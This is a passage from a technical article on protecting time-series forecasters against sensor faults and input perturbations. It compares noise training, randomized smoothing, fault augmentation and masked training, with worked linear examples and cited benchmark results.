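| Traffic | 0.183 → 0.179 | 0.212 → 0.200 | 0.367 → 0.324 | 0.561 → 0.505 |
| Electricity | 0.093 → 0.086 | 0.137 → 0.112 | 0.325 → 0.255 | 0.538 → 0.423 |

On exchange rates, noise training removed almost all the damage from small attacks. On traffic, the gain was modest at every attack size. Yoon and colleagues also attacked the first forecast step. Noise training lowered the average error in 53 of 56 comparisons across both steps, all four datasets and seven attack sizes. The three exceptions all involved large attacks. They were the M4 result at size 1.4 in the table and the first forecast step on traffic at sizes 1.2 and 1.4, where the two models performed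 almost equally badly.

Training on random noise can therefore protect against computed attacks, even when training includes none. The protection weakens as the attack grows. In the M4 data, where a window holds 56 readings, the training noise had a typical total size of about 0.75 on the attack's scale, so the largest attack was nearly twice as big as the noise the model usually received.

A second experiment comes closer to a sensor fault because it resembles a spike in the newest reading. Yoon and colleagues appended one new reading to the history, multiplied it by a factor between 0.1 and 10, and measured how far the later forecasts moved from those made before the reading was added. When they doubled the reading, the forecasts moved by the following amounts.

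| Dataset | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 15.0% | 3.6% |
| M4 daily | 26.9% | 9.7% |
| Traffic | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| Electricity | 8.8% | 3.7% |

The benefit was smaller with a tenfold reading. On the M4 data, for instance, the movement fell only from 72% to 62%. This experiment measures consistency with earlier forecasts, not accuracy, so a model could also score well by ignoring correct new readings.

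### The effect on ordinary accuracy

Noise training often improved forecasts on clean data, which Yoon and colleagues had not expected. It lowered the normalized deviation, averaged over all forecast steps, on the three datasets for which they published this comparison.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Training with noise | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 0.024 ± 0.008 | 0.018 ± 0.001 | 25% |
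| Traffic | 0.131 ± 0.006 | 0.127 ± 0.003 | 3% |
| Electricity | 0.075 ± 0.010 | 0.067 ± 0.005 | 11% |

All three reductions are smaller than the standard deviation across the ordinary training runs, so they are only suggestive. Noise training also raised the clean error for the first forecast day, from 0.008 to 0.013 on exchange rates and from 0.018 to 0.027 on the M4 data, but lowered it for the last day on both. A likely reason is that tomorrow's exchange rate is usually very close to today's, and 10% noise obscures today's rate. Forecasts for a month ahead depend less on the latest value.

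Earlier research linked input noise to better performance on new data, and other work found a similar benefit from noisy targets. Because Yoon and colleagues used both, their experiment cannot separate the two effects. The benefit also varies by dataset, since randomized training raised the average clean error on two of the four SensorFault-Bench datasets and lowered it slightly on the other two.

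### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing also relies on noise, but it leaves the forecaster's parameters alone. It takes a finished model and changes how the model makes each prediction:

1. Make many copies of the current input window.
2. Add independent random noise to each copy.
3. Run the forecaster on every copy.
4. Combine the results, for example by averaging them.

A probabilistic forecaster such as DeepAR can draw one possible future from each noisy copy and pool the draws into a distribution. Smoothing needs no retraining, so an operator can apply it to an existing model. The extra computation happens at prediction time, since 100 noisy copies require 100 runs of the forecaster instead of one. This increase is smaller for DeepAR because it already simulates many futures for each forecast.

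Smoothing a linear forecaster such as DLinear returns the original forecast apart from sampling error, because positive and negative noise cancel in the average. Randomized training does change a linear forecaster, because input noise during training acts like a penalty on large weights.

### What smoothing guarantees

Unlike noise training alone, smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let g be the smoothed forecaster and δ a change to the input window x. Yoon and colleagues prove that, at each future step,

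> W₁( g(x), g(x + δ) ) ≤ C · ‖δ‖

W₁ is the 1-Wasserstein distance, ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and C is a constant that does not depend on the window. The forecast can therefore move at most in proportion to the total size of the change.

A sharper formula applies to very small changes. If the smoothed forecast is normally distributed with standard deviation s, and the smoothing noise has standard deviation σ, it reduces to C = s/σ. With s at 0.3 and σ at 0.5, C is 0.6. A drift of 0.01 standard deviations in all 96 readings of one channel has a total size of about 0.1, so it could move the average quantile by at most roughly 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. More smoothing noise gives a tighter limit, but it also blurs the history the forecaster needs.

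The general guarantee assumes that extreme forecasts are rare for every input. Forecasts with a bounded mean and variance satisfy this assumption, but those of a linear forecaster do not, because they grow without limit as the inputs grow. The proof also assumes an exact average over the noise, which a finite number of noisy copies only approximates. When the noise is scaled to each reading, the changes are scaled the same way.

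A frozen channel produces a very large δ, so the inequality still holds, but the limit is too loose to be useful. If a sensor freezes for 95 hours and its readings are typically wrong by one standard deviation, the total size of the change is about 9.7. Even if the rate of 0.6 from the small-change example held that far, the forecast could move by 5.8 standard deviations. For a 48-hour outage across the 11 continuous Beijing channels, with errors of the same typical size, the total is about 23. These figures assume that the system fills gaps with the last valid reading. If it passes on an empty value instead, there is no numerical difference and the theorem does not apply.

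Lost information is a more basic obstacle. Suppose pollution rises steeply in one history and falls in another, and both sensors freeze at the same early value. The two corrupted channels are identical, so adding noise and averaging cannot reveal which history was real. Yoon and colleagues note that measuring changes in another representation, such as frequencies, can extend the guarantee. That would not help here, because any measure that treated freezing as a small change would also have to treat the rising and falling histories as similar. The guarantee would then require similar forecasts for both histories, even with working sensors.

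### Smoothing in experiments

In Yoon and colleagues' experiments, smoothing mainly helped against large attacks and often reduced accuracy on clean data. On the traffic dataset, smoothing with 50% noise raised the error on clean data at the last step from 0.183 to 0.229 but lowered the error under the largest attack from 0.561 to 0.491. On the electricity dataset, with 10% noise, the error under the largest attack barely changed (0.538 to 0.537).

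Combining noise training with smoothing sometimes worked better than either one alone. On the M4 data, smoothing the noise-trained model lowered its error under the largest last-step attack from 0.493 to 0.415, which is also below the ordinary model's 0.442. Against smaller attacks, smoothing added little to the improvement from noise training.

A separate version of smoothing, designed for the test with a false new reading, adds noise to that reading and to the predictions that DeepAR feeds back to itself, but not to the older history. When the reading was doubled, this version reduced the movement of exchange-rate forecasts from 15.0% to 10.1%, a much smaller reduction than noise training achieved by itself.

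Liu and colleagues extended smoothing to several series at once. Their theorem limits how much a change δ to the input can alter the probability that the forecasts fall below any chosen set of thresholds. The limit is √d · ‖δ‖ / σ, where d is the number of series. It holds for changes of any size and requires no assumption about extreme forecasts.

In practice the limit is very loose. With the ten series and 10% noise that Liu and colleagues used, it exceeds 1 once the total relative change passes about 0.03. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee for larger changes. A total change of 0.03 spread over ten series of 96 readings is about 0.1% per reading, far smaller than the changes their attacks could make.

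The smoothed model had already been trained on noisy inputs, so comparing it with noise training alone isolates the effect of smoothing. When the attacks could alter every series except the targets, smoothing lowered the loss in four of the eight combinations of dataset and attack and raised it in the other four. The largest gain was on Wikipedia page views under the learned attack, where the loss fell from 0.514 to 0.275. Noise training alone improved on the undefended model in seven of the eight combinations, but training against a learned attacker gave a lower loss than noise training in all eight.

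The training methods ranked differently on clean data. On Wikipedia page views, noise training roughly halved the loss, from 0.165 for the undefended model to 0.087, whereas training against the learned attacker raised it.

Windmann and colleagues tested a version of smoothing that discards the most extreme forecasts and averages the rest. In the first of their three training runs, it barely changed clean error on three of the four datasets. Averaged over the five architectures, the change was +0.002 on the Beijing data, +0.003 on the wind turbine data and −0.001 on the transformer data. On the freeway data, clean error rose by 0.011, or about 2%.

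They normally chose the smoothing settings by accuracy on clean validation data, which could favour very light smoothing. When they chose by performance on corrupted validation data instead, all four changes in clean error stayed within 0.001 of their earlier values. Smoothing therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, but other methods gave more protection on three of the datasets. PGD and randomized training reduced degradation most on the Beijing and wind-turbine data, and fault augmentation did so on the freeway data.

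## Fault augmentation: learning from simulated sensor failures

Fault augmentation trains a forecaster on specific simulated sensor failures instead of random noise. During training, a program makes some input channels drift, change scale or freeze, and the forecaster must still predict the correct future values.

Worst-case inputs may not resemble real faults at all, which is one reason to simulate faults directly. Adams, DeCollo and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Sensor Faults on Condition Monitoring of a Hydraulic Actuator*, point out that a search for the most harmful input may select examples that a real system could not produce.

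### The training procedure

The objective averages the loss over simulated faults:

> minimize over θ: the average over training windows and random faults D of L( f(D(x); θ), y )

D is a randomly drawn fault that turns the window x into a faulty version. For some windows D changes nothing, so the forecaster also trains on clean examples. Training repeats six steps:

1. Take a batch of training windows.
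2. Choose at random which windows to corrupt.
3. For each of these, draw a fault type, a severity, the affected channels and the hours when the fault is active.
4. Apply the fault to the input and leave the target unchanged.
5. Run the forecaster on the whole batch and compute the error against the actual future.
6. Update the parameters to reduce that error.

Each update costs about as much as in randomized training, because the program needs no gradients to simulate a fault.

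The program adds simulated faults to each input window separately, because adding them to the whole series would also corrupt the targets and train the forecaster to predict faulty readings.

The trend rule from the earlier examples shows what a single update does. It starts with a weight of −1 on the earlier reading and 2 on the last one. The true readings are 0.4 and 0.6, the next true value is 0.7, and the learning rate is 0.1.

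| | Readings received | Forecast | Squared error | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.01 | −1.01, 1.99 |
| Readings 1.5 times too large | 0.6, 0.9 | 1.20 | 0.25 | −1.06, 1.91 |
| Frozen sensor | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.09 | −0.98, 2.02 |

The scaling fault lowers both weights and the frozen sensor raises both, so training this rule on a mixture of faults produces a compromise. A larger network can do better if it distinguishes the faults, for example by detecting a flat stretch or a disagreement between channels.

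### Choosing the faults

Very mild simulated faults have little effect, and very strong ones push forecasts toward the average. A very small or very large size limit has the same effects in adversarial training. For example, if a simulated fault freezes Beijing's PM2.5 reading for four days, that channel holds almost no information about current pollution. After training on many such examples, a forecaster may also predict values too close to the average when the sensor works, especially if it cannot distinguish a frozen reading from steady pollution.

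**Frequency.** Windmann and colleagues train each model on 10,000 windows. Corrupting 5% of them, split evenly among seven fault types, would give only about 71 windows of each type per pass through the data. Drawing new faults on every pass adds variety. If too many windows are faulty, their large errors can dominate the updates. In the table above, the window with the scaling fault contributes as much squared error as 25 clean windows.

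**Channels.** Only one of the 11 continuous Beijing channels records the target. If each simulated fault affects one randomly chosen channel, the target's history is faulty in 9% of the corrupted windows. Single-channel faults also do little to prepare a forecaster for a power cut that interrupts every channel at once, because the other channels always remain available during training.

Short-range forecasts often depend most on the newest readings. A six-hour gap can occupy 91 positions in a 96-hour window, and only one of them includes the newest reading. A program that spreads gaps evenly across these positions will therefore rarely simulate an outage still in progress when the forecaster makes its prediction.

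Adams and colleagues released an open-source fault injector that simulates drift, constant offsets, stuck values, two kinds of noise and a sensor with no output. It marks missing output as "not a number". If the live system instead repeats the last valid reading, the training program should fill gaps the same way, so that the forecaster is trained on the kind of input it will receive.

The simulated faults should also resemble those in the field. Training only on simulated upward drift may teach the forecaster to correct its predictions downward, which would increase its error when a sensor drifts downward. Windmann and colleagues recommend validating models against recorded faults from the intended system. Their fault ranges, limit on affected channels and distribution of severities are adjustable, so an operator with good maintenance records could match them to the faults on record.

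### The risk to clean accuracy

Adams and colleagues studied what happens when faults are present only in the training data. They used records from 17 sensors on a hydraulic test rig to classify the condition of its cooler, valve, pump and accumulator. They trained decision trees and random forests, which combine many trees, on the average of each sensor's signal, its variance, or both.

In the first experiment, one sensor was noisy or had a constant offset in every training example but worked normally during testing. Accuracy barely changed, even with large faults, probably because the other sensors carried much of the same information.

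The researchers then corrupted more and more sensors, starting with the least important. With noise, models that used only averages lost little accuracy until more than ten sensors were faulty, because random errors mostly cancel in an average. Constant offsets do not cancel, so they soon reduced these models' accuracy. Noise harmed models that used only variances almost immediately, but offsets had no effect on them because adding a constant does not change a variance.

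These models classify equipment rather than forecast, so the thresholds may not carry over. The experiment still shows why fault augmentation should include clean examples. A model trained only on readings with the same offset learns the wrong normal level for that sensor.

How researchers choose settings also affects the balance between clean accuracy and protection. Windmann and colleagues tried up to 40 settings for each combination of dataset, architecture and method. They usually chose by error on clean validation data, which can favour settings that inject mild or infrequent faults. When they chose by error on corrupted validation data instead, fault augmentation's average reduction in degradation on the Beijing data rose from 0.039 to 0.090 in the first training run. The paper does not list the probability of injecting a fault or the settings searched.

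### The seven transfer faults

Windmann and colleagues reserve seven simulated faults in SensorFault-Bench for training and call them transfer faults. These faults affect only continuous channels. Six come from a list of sensor failures in *From Faults to Features* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2025), and Windmann and colleagues added the seventh, packet loss.

The example column shows how the strongest version of each fault changes the standardized readings 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. In these examples, gradual changes begin at the first reading and the packet-loss burst begins at the third.

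| Transfer fault | Mechanism | Range | Example | Nearest tested fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear drift | An offset grows steadily | Final offset from 0 to 1 | 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25, 3 | Drift |
| Nonlinear drift | An offset grows at an increasing rate | Linear and quadratic parts, each from 0 to 0.5 | 0, 0.66, 1.38, 2.16, 3 | Drift |
| Constant scaling | One factor multiplies every reading | Factor from 1 to 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Attenuation, but in the opposite direction |
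| Time-varying scaling | The factor grows steadily | Final factor from 1 to 2 | 0, 0.63, 1.5, 2.63, 4 | Attenuation, but in the opposite direction |
| Constant trimming | Readings stop at an upper and a lower bound | Bounds from ±3 to ±1 | 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 1 | Attenuation, for extreme readings only |
| Varying trimming | The part of a reading beyond the bound shrinks | Bounds from ±3 to ±1, with the excess keeping 100% to 60% of its size | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.3, 1.6 | Attenuation, for extreme readings only |
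| Packet loss | Bursts of readings repeat the last valid one | Start value from 0 to 0.25, continuation value from 0 to 0.9 | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Stuck sensor and missing data |

The two drift faults used in training are close to the tested fault, which adds a constant offset of up to 0.75. At full strength, linear drift adds 0.5 on average but 1.0 to the newest reading, so it can be harsher than the tested fault for a forecaster that relies mainly on recent values.

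Packet loss also closely resembles some of the tested faults, but it differs in duration. If its two values are the hourly chances that a burst starts and continues, the average burst lasts 10 hours at full strength, and bursts cover about 70% of the window. Valid readings still arrive between bursts, whereas a stuck sensor in the test can go 95 hours without one.

Trimming is a weaker match for attenuation, which shrinks every reading that differs from the average. Trimming changes only readings beyond a threshold. If a channel's readings are normally distributed, trimming at three standard deviations affects about 0.3% of them, and trimming at one standard deviation affects about 32%.

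Training on scaling faults could even make a forecaster less accurate under attenuation. For example, a forecaster might predict a series that hardly changes from hour to hour by multiplying the last reading by a fixed weight. With clean data, the best weight is 1. If half of the training windows contain a scaling fault, with factors spread evenly between 1 and 2, the best weight falls to 0.75. The table shows the squared error when the true value is 1.

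| Reading received | Weight of 1 | Weight of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (1) | 0 | 0.06 |
| Twice as large (2) | 1 | 0.25 |
| A quarter as large (0.25) | 0.56 | 0.66 |

Training on amplified readings makes this forecaster respond less to its input, but attenuated readings require a stronger response. A network with several channels might avoid the problem by detecting that one sensor's readings are inconsistent with the others.

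No transfer fault resembles noise, spikes or time stretching. Severe time compression ends in a repeated reading, a feature it shares with packet loss, but packet loss never speeds up the signal. Any protection against these tested faults would have to come from a more general change, such as relying less on any single reading or channel.

### Training on the tested faults or on related ones

Suppose an engineer trains a forecaster on simulated drift and tests it with the same simulator. A lower error shows that the forecaster can learn to handle this kind of drift, which is useful if maintenance records confirm that the sensors fail this way. But the forecaster may have learned details of the simulator, for example that an offset is always positive and lasts for the whole window. It could then fail on a sensor that drifts downward or jumps halfway through the window.

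Training a forecaster on faults that are related to the tested ones, but not the same, shows whether the protection extends to faults it has not seen. A gain is better evidence that the forecaster will handle unanticipated failures than a gain from training on the tested faults themselves, although it still comes from simulated data. A poor result is harder to interpret, because the method may be ineffective or the training faults may be too different from the tested ones.

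Windmann and colleagues test fault augmentation only with training faults that are related to the eight tested faults, so their scores do not show how well it would work if the forecaster were trained on those eight. An operator who knows which faults are common at a site could include them in training, so the benchmark may underestimate the method's value there.

### Pretraining a model to repair faulty signals

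Brandt and colleagues also train on simulated faults, but they first teach the model to reconstruct the correct signal. Their model estimates how fast a racing car is sliding sideways. Sensors that measure this directly are expensive, so the model infers it from engine speed, steering angle, acceleration and other readings. It estimates the current speed rather than forecasting a future one, but its inputs are unreliable in the same way as a forecaster's.

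They list seven types of sensor failure: constant bias, drift, a sensor stuck at one value, noise, outliers, trimming and scaling. Pretraining uses simplified versions of three of them:

- Mean masking replaces readings with the channel's average.
- Bias masking adds a constant offset of up to three standard deviations in either direction.
- Noise masking adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.

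Each training window covers one second and holds 20 readings from each of 11 channels. The program corrupts about 10% of the readings, in runs that average 20 steps, so a typical fault affects one channel for the whole window. A transformer encoder converts the faulty window into an internal representation, from which a second network reconstructs the original readings. The loss counts only the corrupted positions, so copying healthy readings does not lower it. To repair a channel that is faulty throughout, the model has to learn how the channels relate to one another.

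After 600 passes through the data, Brandt and colleagues freeze the encoder and replace the reconstruction network with a small one that estimates sideways velocity. They train this network for another 50 passes without adding simulated faults, so any protection has to come from the encoder.

The model was trained on recordings of expert drivers in a 1963 Corvette and tested on another recording from the same track and on recordings from a second track. Each simulated fault affected one channel at a time, by adding a bias of one standard deviation, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.4, replacing the readings with their average, or doubling them. The bias and noise were milder than the strongest versions used in training, and the model had never trained on doubled readings.

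Brandt and colleagues compared the full method with a model without pretraining and with one that used only mean masking, the usual approach for time series.

| Test | Result of training with all three masks |
|---|---|
| No fault | Better than no pretraining on the familiar track, about equal on the new one |
| Noise | A small improvement |
| Bias | The lowest error of the three models |
| Channel replaced with its average | An improvement, but mean masking alone did best |
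| Doubled readings | Strong performance, although this fault was new |

Specialized training thus protected best against the one fault it covered, but the model with mean masking alone handled bias on the new track worse than the model without pretraining.

In tests of different mask combinations, bias masking was essential for both bias and scaling faults. A plausible explanation is that many signals change little within the one-second window, so doubling them is almost the same as adding a constant. Brandt and colleagues make a similar assumption when they use bias as a stand-in for drift, outliers, trimming and scaling. They add that longer windows or slower sampling may require more fault types. In a four-day window of air-quality data, doubling a signal also doubles its daily swings, which a constant offset leaves unchanged.

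The comparison with mean masking isolates the effect of the choice of simulated faults, because both models used the same architecture and training schedule. The comparison with no pretraining is less clear, because that model trained for 50 passes instead of 650, learned no reconstruction task and did not freeze its encoder. The main experiments also lack a model trained directly on sideways velocity with the same simulated faults, so they do not show whether reconstruction works better than ordinary fault augmentation.

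Brandt and colleagues then let the model help steer a modified Lexus LC 500 around a test circuit while they corrupted one wheel-speed sensor at a time. With the model without pretraining, the safety driver had to intervene within seconds on the first attempt, and the car crossed the virtual track limits on the second. With the pretrained model, the car followed a stable path. The main exception was the forward-speed sensor. Corrupting it made the car unstable even with the pretrained model. During that test, the model without pretraining ran in the background without controlling the car, and its estimates deteriorated even more.

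This is a harder test than SensorFault-Bench in one respect, because a poor estimate changes how the car moves and so affects the next readings.

### Training with missing channels

A simpler approach is to hide some inputs at random during training, so that the model learns not to depend on any one sensor. Skand, Pandit and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust*, apply this idea to robots, where a failed sensor can cause a fall. They also use an encoder designed to cope with the missing inputs. Earlier methods instead recovered the missing values or adjusted the robot's control system after deployment.

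For a forecaster, the value that replaces masked readings matters. Masking often sets standardized readings to zero. A long run of exact zeros is easy to recognize, so the model can learn to treat it as a sign of a missing channel. A stuck sensor gives no such sign, so masking with zeros may protect against it less than the similarity of the two faults suggests. Freezing the channel at its last valid reading during training would simulate a stuck sensor more closely.

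The program must also specify whether channels fail separately or together. If it drops each of the 12 Beijing channels independently with 10% probability, it hides the target's history in 10% of windows and leaves all channels intact in 28%. The chance of losing all 12 at once is one in a trillion, so preparing the forecaster for a complete outage requires a separate fault that drops every channel at once.

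Masking and reconstruction both work best when the remaining sensors provide enough information. *VCR* (2026), a study of wearable health monitors, warns that training a model to reconstruct an entirely absent signal can make it less robust, because the model can learn to invent details that cannot be inferred from the other sensors. The paper proposes training the model to learn only what the available signals support.

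The car and the wearable devices may differ mainly in how closely their sensors are related. Steering, acceleration and rotation are physically linked, so a model can often infer one from the others. Windmann and colleagues describe the overlap between channels in their Beijing and wind-turbine data as low to medium. A forecaster trained with missing channels could learn to use that overlap, but it could not recover a local pollution spike that only the failed sensor would have recorded.

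## Why each method protects against some faults and not others

For a linear forecaster such as DLinear, the error under corrupted inputs follows a simple formula, so we can see exactly what each training method rewards. The same formula is a starting point for understanding neural networks.

### The loss each method minimizes

Let wᵢ be the weight that a linear forecaster gives to reading xᵢ, and let r be its residual on clean data, the true future value minus the forecast. If a fault changes each reading by an amount δᵢ, the squared error becomes

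> ( r − Σ wᵢδᵢ )²

The three methods put different changes δ into this expression.

**Randomized training** draws every change independently, with mean zero and standard deviation s. Expanding the square gives r² − 2r Σ wᵢδᵢ + (Σ wᵢδᵢ)². Over many draws the middle term averages to zero, and so do the products of changes to different readings. The average loss is therefore

> r² + s² Σ wᵢ²

Training with noise thus has the same effect as training on clean data with a penalty on the sum of squared weights. In *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, Bishop (1995) proved that small noise has a similar effect in neural networks, where it acts as a penalty on the squared derivatives of the output with respect to each input. In a linear forecaster these derivatives are the weights, and the equivalence holds for noise of any size.

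**Adversarial training** may change each reading by at most ε. The most harmful choice moves every reading by the full ε, up or down depending on the sign of its weight, so that all the effects push the forecast further from the truth. The loss is

> ( |r| + ε Σ |wᵢ| )²

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) gives a general form of this formula that covers other kinds of size limit. The formula makes PGD unnecessary for a linear forecaster, because the worst case is known in advance. Multiplied out, the loss is r² + 2ε|r| Σ|wᵢ| + ε²(Σ|wᵢ|)², so large weights increase the loss most in windows that the model already forecasts badly.

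Both formulas reproduce the earlier results for the trend rule, which has weights of 2 and −1 and a residual of −0.1. With s and ε at 0.1, noise gives 0.01 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.06, and the adversary gives (0.1 + 0.1 × 3)² = 0.16.

**Fault augmentation** averages the loss over simulated faults D, each of which changes reading i by δᵢ = D(x)ᵢ − xᵢ:

> average over D of ( r − Σ wᵢδᵢ )²

The expected loss depends on the fault. An offset of size d, equally likely to be positive or negative, gives r² + d²(Σwᵢ)². The weights are added before squaring, so positive and negative weights can cancel. A spike of height h that hits one of n readings at random, and is equally likely to point up or down, gives r² + h² Σwᵢ²/n. The second term is the noise penalty on a different scale. A frozen sensor changes the readings by amounts that depend on the readings themselves, so the loss depends on how closely old readings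 are related to the future, which a penalty on the size of the weights does not measure.

### Repeating the last reading or averaging the last four

Suppose hourly readings follow an autoregressive process with mean 0 and variance 1, where each reading equals 0.9 times the previous one plus a random shock. The correlation between two readings is 0.9 if they are one hour apart, 0.81 at two hours, 0.729 at three and 0.656 at four.

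Forecaster A repeats the last reading and has a clean error of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.200. Forecaster B averages the last four readings. This average has variance 0.88113 and covariance 0.77378 with the next reading, so B's clean error is 1 + 0.88113 − 2 × 0.77378 = 0.334.

The table shows their errors under the strongest value faults from SensorFault-Bench and under a short freeze. The spike hits a random hour in a 96-hour window, as in the benchmark.

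| Condition | A: last reading | B: average of four |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.200 | 0.334 |
| Noise with standard deviation 1 | 1.200 | 0.584 |
| One spike of 7.5 | 0.792 | 0.482 |
| Offset of 0.75 | 0.763 | 0.896 |
| Attenuation to 25% | 0.613 | 0.668 |
| Last three readings frozen at the fourth-last | 0.688 | 0.688 |

Averaging reduces the effect of noise because independent errors partly cancel. A puts a weight of 1 on a single reading, while B puts 0.25 on each of four, so their squared weights add up to 1 and 0.25. Noise therefore adds a quarter as much squared error to B's forecast as to A's. A spike is four times as likely to hit one of B's readings as A's, but each hit adds only a sixteenth as much squared error.

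An offset of 0.75 moves both forecasts by the full 0.75 and adds 0.5625 to both errors, because each forecaster's weights add up to 1. The freeze makes the two forecasts identical, because the average of four equal readings is the same as the last one. Both forecasters return a value from four hours before the target, which gives an error of 2 − 2 × 0.656 = 0.688.

Randomized training would select B over A once the standard deviation of the training noise exceeds about 0.42, because B's lower noise penalty then outweighs its higher error on clean data. Adversarial training would always select A, because A has the lower clean error and averaging does not reduce the adversarial penalty: the absolute weights add up to 1 in both forecasters.

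### The weights each method would choose

Training can produce forecasters other than A and B. The next table gives the best weights on the last four readings for the same process, assuming normally distributed shocks and unlimited training data. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the adversary has a limit of 0.5, and fault augmentation freezes the last three readings in half the windows.

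| Training | Weights, newest reading first | Clean | Noise | Offset | Attenuation | Freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90, 0, 0, 0 | 0.190 | 1.000 | 0.646 | 0.646 | 0.629 |
| Randomized | 0.49, 0.20, 0.09, 0.04 | 0.228 | 0.520 | 0.611 | 0.690 | 0.598 |
| Adversarial | 0.66, 0, 0, 0 | 0.248 | 0.683 | 0.493 | 0.730 | 0.570 |
| Frozen inputs | 0.84, −0.01, −0.01, −0.06 | 0.205 | 0.915 | 0.538 | 0.685 | 0.582 |

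Randomized training spreads the weight over several readings and reduces the total weight from 0.90 to 0.83. It nearly halves the error under noise but barely reduces the error under an offset.

Adversarial training keeps all the weight on the newest reading and reduces it to 0.66, because moving weight to older readings would make the forecast less accurate without lowering the sum of absolute weights. The Lasso, a standard regression method that penalizes this sum, behaves similarly. Ribeiro and colleagues compared the two methods on records of 442 diabetes patients and found that both gave almost the same coefficients across a range of penalty strengths. They also derive the limit at which every weight becomes zero. For this process it is about 1.13 standard deviations, and a forecaster trained with a larger limit would ignore its input and always predict the average.

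The smaller total weight helps against offsets. When all weights are positive, the adversary's worst attack is itself an offset, because raising or lowering every reading by ε moves the forecast as far as possible. Adversarial training then trains the forecaster on drift in the more harmful direction. When some weights are positive and others negative, the worst attack raises some readings and lowers others, so less of the training carries over to drift.

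All three methods increase the error under attenuation because they shrink the weights, and compensating for attenuated readings requires larger ones. Training on amplified readings had the same effect in the earlier example.

The adversarially trained forecaster has the lowest error on frozen inputs, partly by coincidence. Adversarial training produced a weight of 0.66 for other reasons, and this is very close to 0.656, the best weight for a reading four hours older than the target. If the sensor has been stuck for longer and its reading is 24 hours older than the target, the best weight is 0.08, which gives an error of 0.99. The ordinary forecaster's error is then 1.67 and the adversarially trained forecaster's is 1.33, both worse than always predicting the average.

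The adversarially trained forecaster also applies its lower weight when the sensor works, which raises clean error from 0.190 to 0.248. Fault augmentation has a similar problem here, because its single set of weights is a compromise between working and frozen sensors. A neural network that detected the flat run could use a weight of 0.9 for working sensors and 0.656 for the short freeze, which would give the lowest possible errors, 0.190 and 0.570. Of the three methods, only fault augmentation gives the network flat runs to learn from. Gaussian noise almost never produces one, and an adversary with a small limit can flatten only readings that were already nearly equal.

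### When several channels carry the same information

With more than one channel, randomized training can also protect against offsets and frozen sensors. Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity. A forecaster could put a weight of 1 on one sensor or 0.5 on each. The sum of squared weights is 1 with one sensor and 0.5 with both, so noise training favours using both. If an offset of 0.75 then affects one of the two sensors at random, it adds an average of 0.14 to the squared error of a forecaster that uses both, compared with 0.28 for a forecaster that uses only one.

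The adversarial penalty is the same whether a linear forecaster puts its weight on one channel or spreads it across several, so the penalty does not encourage spreading. Spreading can help only forecasters that combine channels, such as GRU, ModernTCN and TSMixer, and it does not help when a fault affects all channels at once, as missing data does in SensorFault-Bench.

### Fast and slow disturbances

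Research on image recognition describes a similar pattern in terms of frequency. Any window of readings is a sum of waves, ranging from a constant level and slow swings (low frequency) to hour-by-hour jitter (high frequency).

Forecaster A passes every wave at full strength. Forecaster B passes a constant level in full and a daily cycle at 96%, but cancels waves that repeat every two or four hours. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) measures this kind of response in neural networks by taking the gradient of the output with respect to the input and splitting it into frequencies. For a linear forecaster, that gradient is the list of weights.

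Noise and single spikes spread their energy evenly over all frequencies, so a forecaster that ignores fast waves avoids much of the damage. Ignoring fast waves helps less against offsets, attenuation and long freezes, because their errors are mostly slow. An offset is constant, so its frequency is zero. Attenuation shrinks every wave by the same fraction, so in slowly changing data, where the slow waves are largest, most of the error is slow. In a long freeze, the gap between the frozen value and the true one persists from hour to hour.

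*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Lopes and colleagues, 2019) tested this explanation on image classifiers. The researchers compared versions of the same network trained normally, trained with Gaussian noise and trained with adversarial attacks, measuring each version's accuracy on 15 kinds of corrupted image. The table gives some of the results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, as percentages averaged over five levels of severity.

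| Test images | Ordinary | Noise training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 82.1 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 |

Both methods helped with noise and blur, which mainly affect fine detail, and hurt with fog and reduced contrast, which change broad areas. Reduced contrast is the closest counterpart to attenuation, which also became more harmful after noise training in the linear example. The evidence that adversarial training hurts on low-contrast images is weaker. The adversarially trained network was 5.3 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one on these images, but it was already 9.0 points less accurate on clean ones, so the poorer result may reflect lower accuracy overall. Its deficit on fog was larger, at 17.4 points.

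Yin and colleagues also added noise restricted to chosen frequencies. With noise in only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the other two. With high-frequency noise, the other two did far better. Filtering fine detail out of an ordinary network's inputs had similar effects to noise training, which supports the explanation that frequency causes these differences.

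Slow disturbances are harder to train against, possibly because the useful signal is also mostly low-frequency. Most of the content of natural images is in low frequencies, so a network can filter out high frequencies without losing much accuracy, but filtering out low frequencies would remove most of the content. The same is true of the autoregressive series, whose recent readings are nearly equal, so averaging them loses little information.

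### Later image studies

Later studies mostly confirm the problem with fog and contrast but disagree about the overall effect of adversarial training. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that ordinary adversarial training can strongly reduce robustness to corruptions, especially fog and contrast.

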